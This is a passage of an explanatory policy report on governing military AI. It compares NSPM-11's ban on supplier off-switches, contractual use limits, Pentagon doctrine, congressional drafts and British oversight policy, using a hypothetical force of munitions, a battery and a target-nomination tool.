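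The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability for attacks. Officers obey a president whom voters can remove, and nobody elected Anthropic. The White House emphasised this point in NSPM-11, attributing public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Supplier control could also cause practical problems. If the supplier of the invented force's recognition software could withdraw it during a war, the battery might stop recognising rockets while they were falling on the town. A force with ten suppliers would also have to keep track of ten sets of forbidden uses.

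The case for contractual limits is that the company that trained a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. Requiring only that use be lawful is also a weak limit, because governments that all accept the law of war disagree on whether a user must be able to stop a weapon. A policy of any lawful use lets the Pentagon settle that question alone, while contractual limits give people outside the chain of command some say.

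That say may have little effect. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can buy from another, and a supplier that never sees classified operations will struggle to tell whether the customer has broken the contract. A limit in a contract looks more like a temporary measure until legislators act than a replacement for a law.

A ban on "fully autonomous weapons" also becomes unclear in a connected force. A company's language model might only summarise intelligence reports, which the nomination tool uses to propose a search area where the munitions choose vehicles. The language model selects no target and fires nothing, but a mistake in a summary could send all hundred munitions to the wrong valley. If the ban in the company's contract covers only the model's own task, the company has nothing to object to. If it covers everything the summaries feed into, the company would have to understand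 the whole force to know whether the ban had been broken.

NSPM-11 adopts the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

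The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The wording seems narrower, because it concerns a company's *capability* to prevent use, which a supplier that can only sue after a breach doesn't have. A model trained to refuse certain requests is a harder case, since its refusals do prevent some uses. Termination also requires a repeated pattern of conduct, so one contract disagreement might not be enough. However, the agencies that apply the memorandum may prefer the broad reading.

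The rule against a supplier's off switch improves security, whoever was right about Anthropic, because an intruder who gets into the supplier's network can use any control the supplier has over the munitions. But the rule also slows the response to faults. If the supplier discovers the camouflage-netting fault on a Friday night, it can't disable the software itself and has to find an official who will, while the munitions keep flying. A force could reduce the delay by giving suppliers the number of a duty officer who can ground the munitions at any hour.

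Ending a contract can also increase the risk of common-cause failure. If a force splits its munitions between two suppliers' recognition software and the government then drops one supplier, the force loses the protection of using two products. A one-year exception would give the force time to find a replacement.

### British policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence also uses flexible wording. In Joint Service Publication 936 (version of 13 November 2024), it asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army. In its wider policy, the ministry promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The first phrase is the campaigners' own, but "context-appropriate" lets the ministry decide how much involvement each use needs. Because Joint Service Publication 936 covers AI in defence generally, it would apply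 to the nomination tool as well as the weapons.

Britain may be reconsidering whether to let AI choose targets in war, but the evidence is thin and second-hand. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru about the American doctrine, says in a single line that the Financial Times reported Britain might allow this. The line doesn't establish whether ministers had decided anything, or whether "choose" meant proposing targets to a person or attacking them.

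Differences between allies matter most when their systems operate side by side. If the invented force's munitions were American and its battery British, each country could apply its own standard to its own equipment and conclude that a human was exercising enough oversight. Neither conclusion would show that the battery could tell the munitions from enemy drones. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down an approaching British Tornado.

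### The invented force under each instrument

| Instrument | What it covers | Who enforces it | Who can waive or change it | Effect on the invented force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | One weapon system | Senior Pentagon officials | The deputy secretary can waive most of the review | The munitions need senior review, the battery probably doesn't, and the tool is outside |
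| NSPM-11 | AI systems in national security agencies, and the contracts for them | Heads of agencies | Heads of agencies can keep a supplier for up to a year | The officer must be able to monitor and correct all three kinds of system, and the supplier can't switch off the software |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | How the armed forces choose targets | Commanders | The Joint Staff can revise it | None yet; later the tool might start actions while the officer watches |
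| Autonomous Warfare Command | Uncrewed systems from several services | Its commander, under the defence secretary | The secretary could take back delegated powers | One person might answer for how the munitions and the battery work together |
| Senate committee draft | Autonomous weapons and military AI | The Pentagon, with checks by its test office | Congress, though the present waiver could survive in the final text | The munitions must send their records before impact, and the force must report near misses |
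| House committee draft | Weapons, plus software for planning and choosing targets | The Pentagon | The Pentagon would have wide discretion | The tool comes under written rules for the first time |
| A supplier's contract | One company's model | The company, if it learns of a breach | The company can agree to new terms | The software might be allowed in the tool but not in the munitions |
| British policy | AI in defence | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry can revise it | Somebody must oversee all three kinds of system, to a degree the ministry decides |
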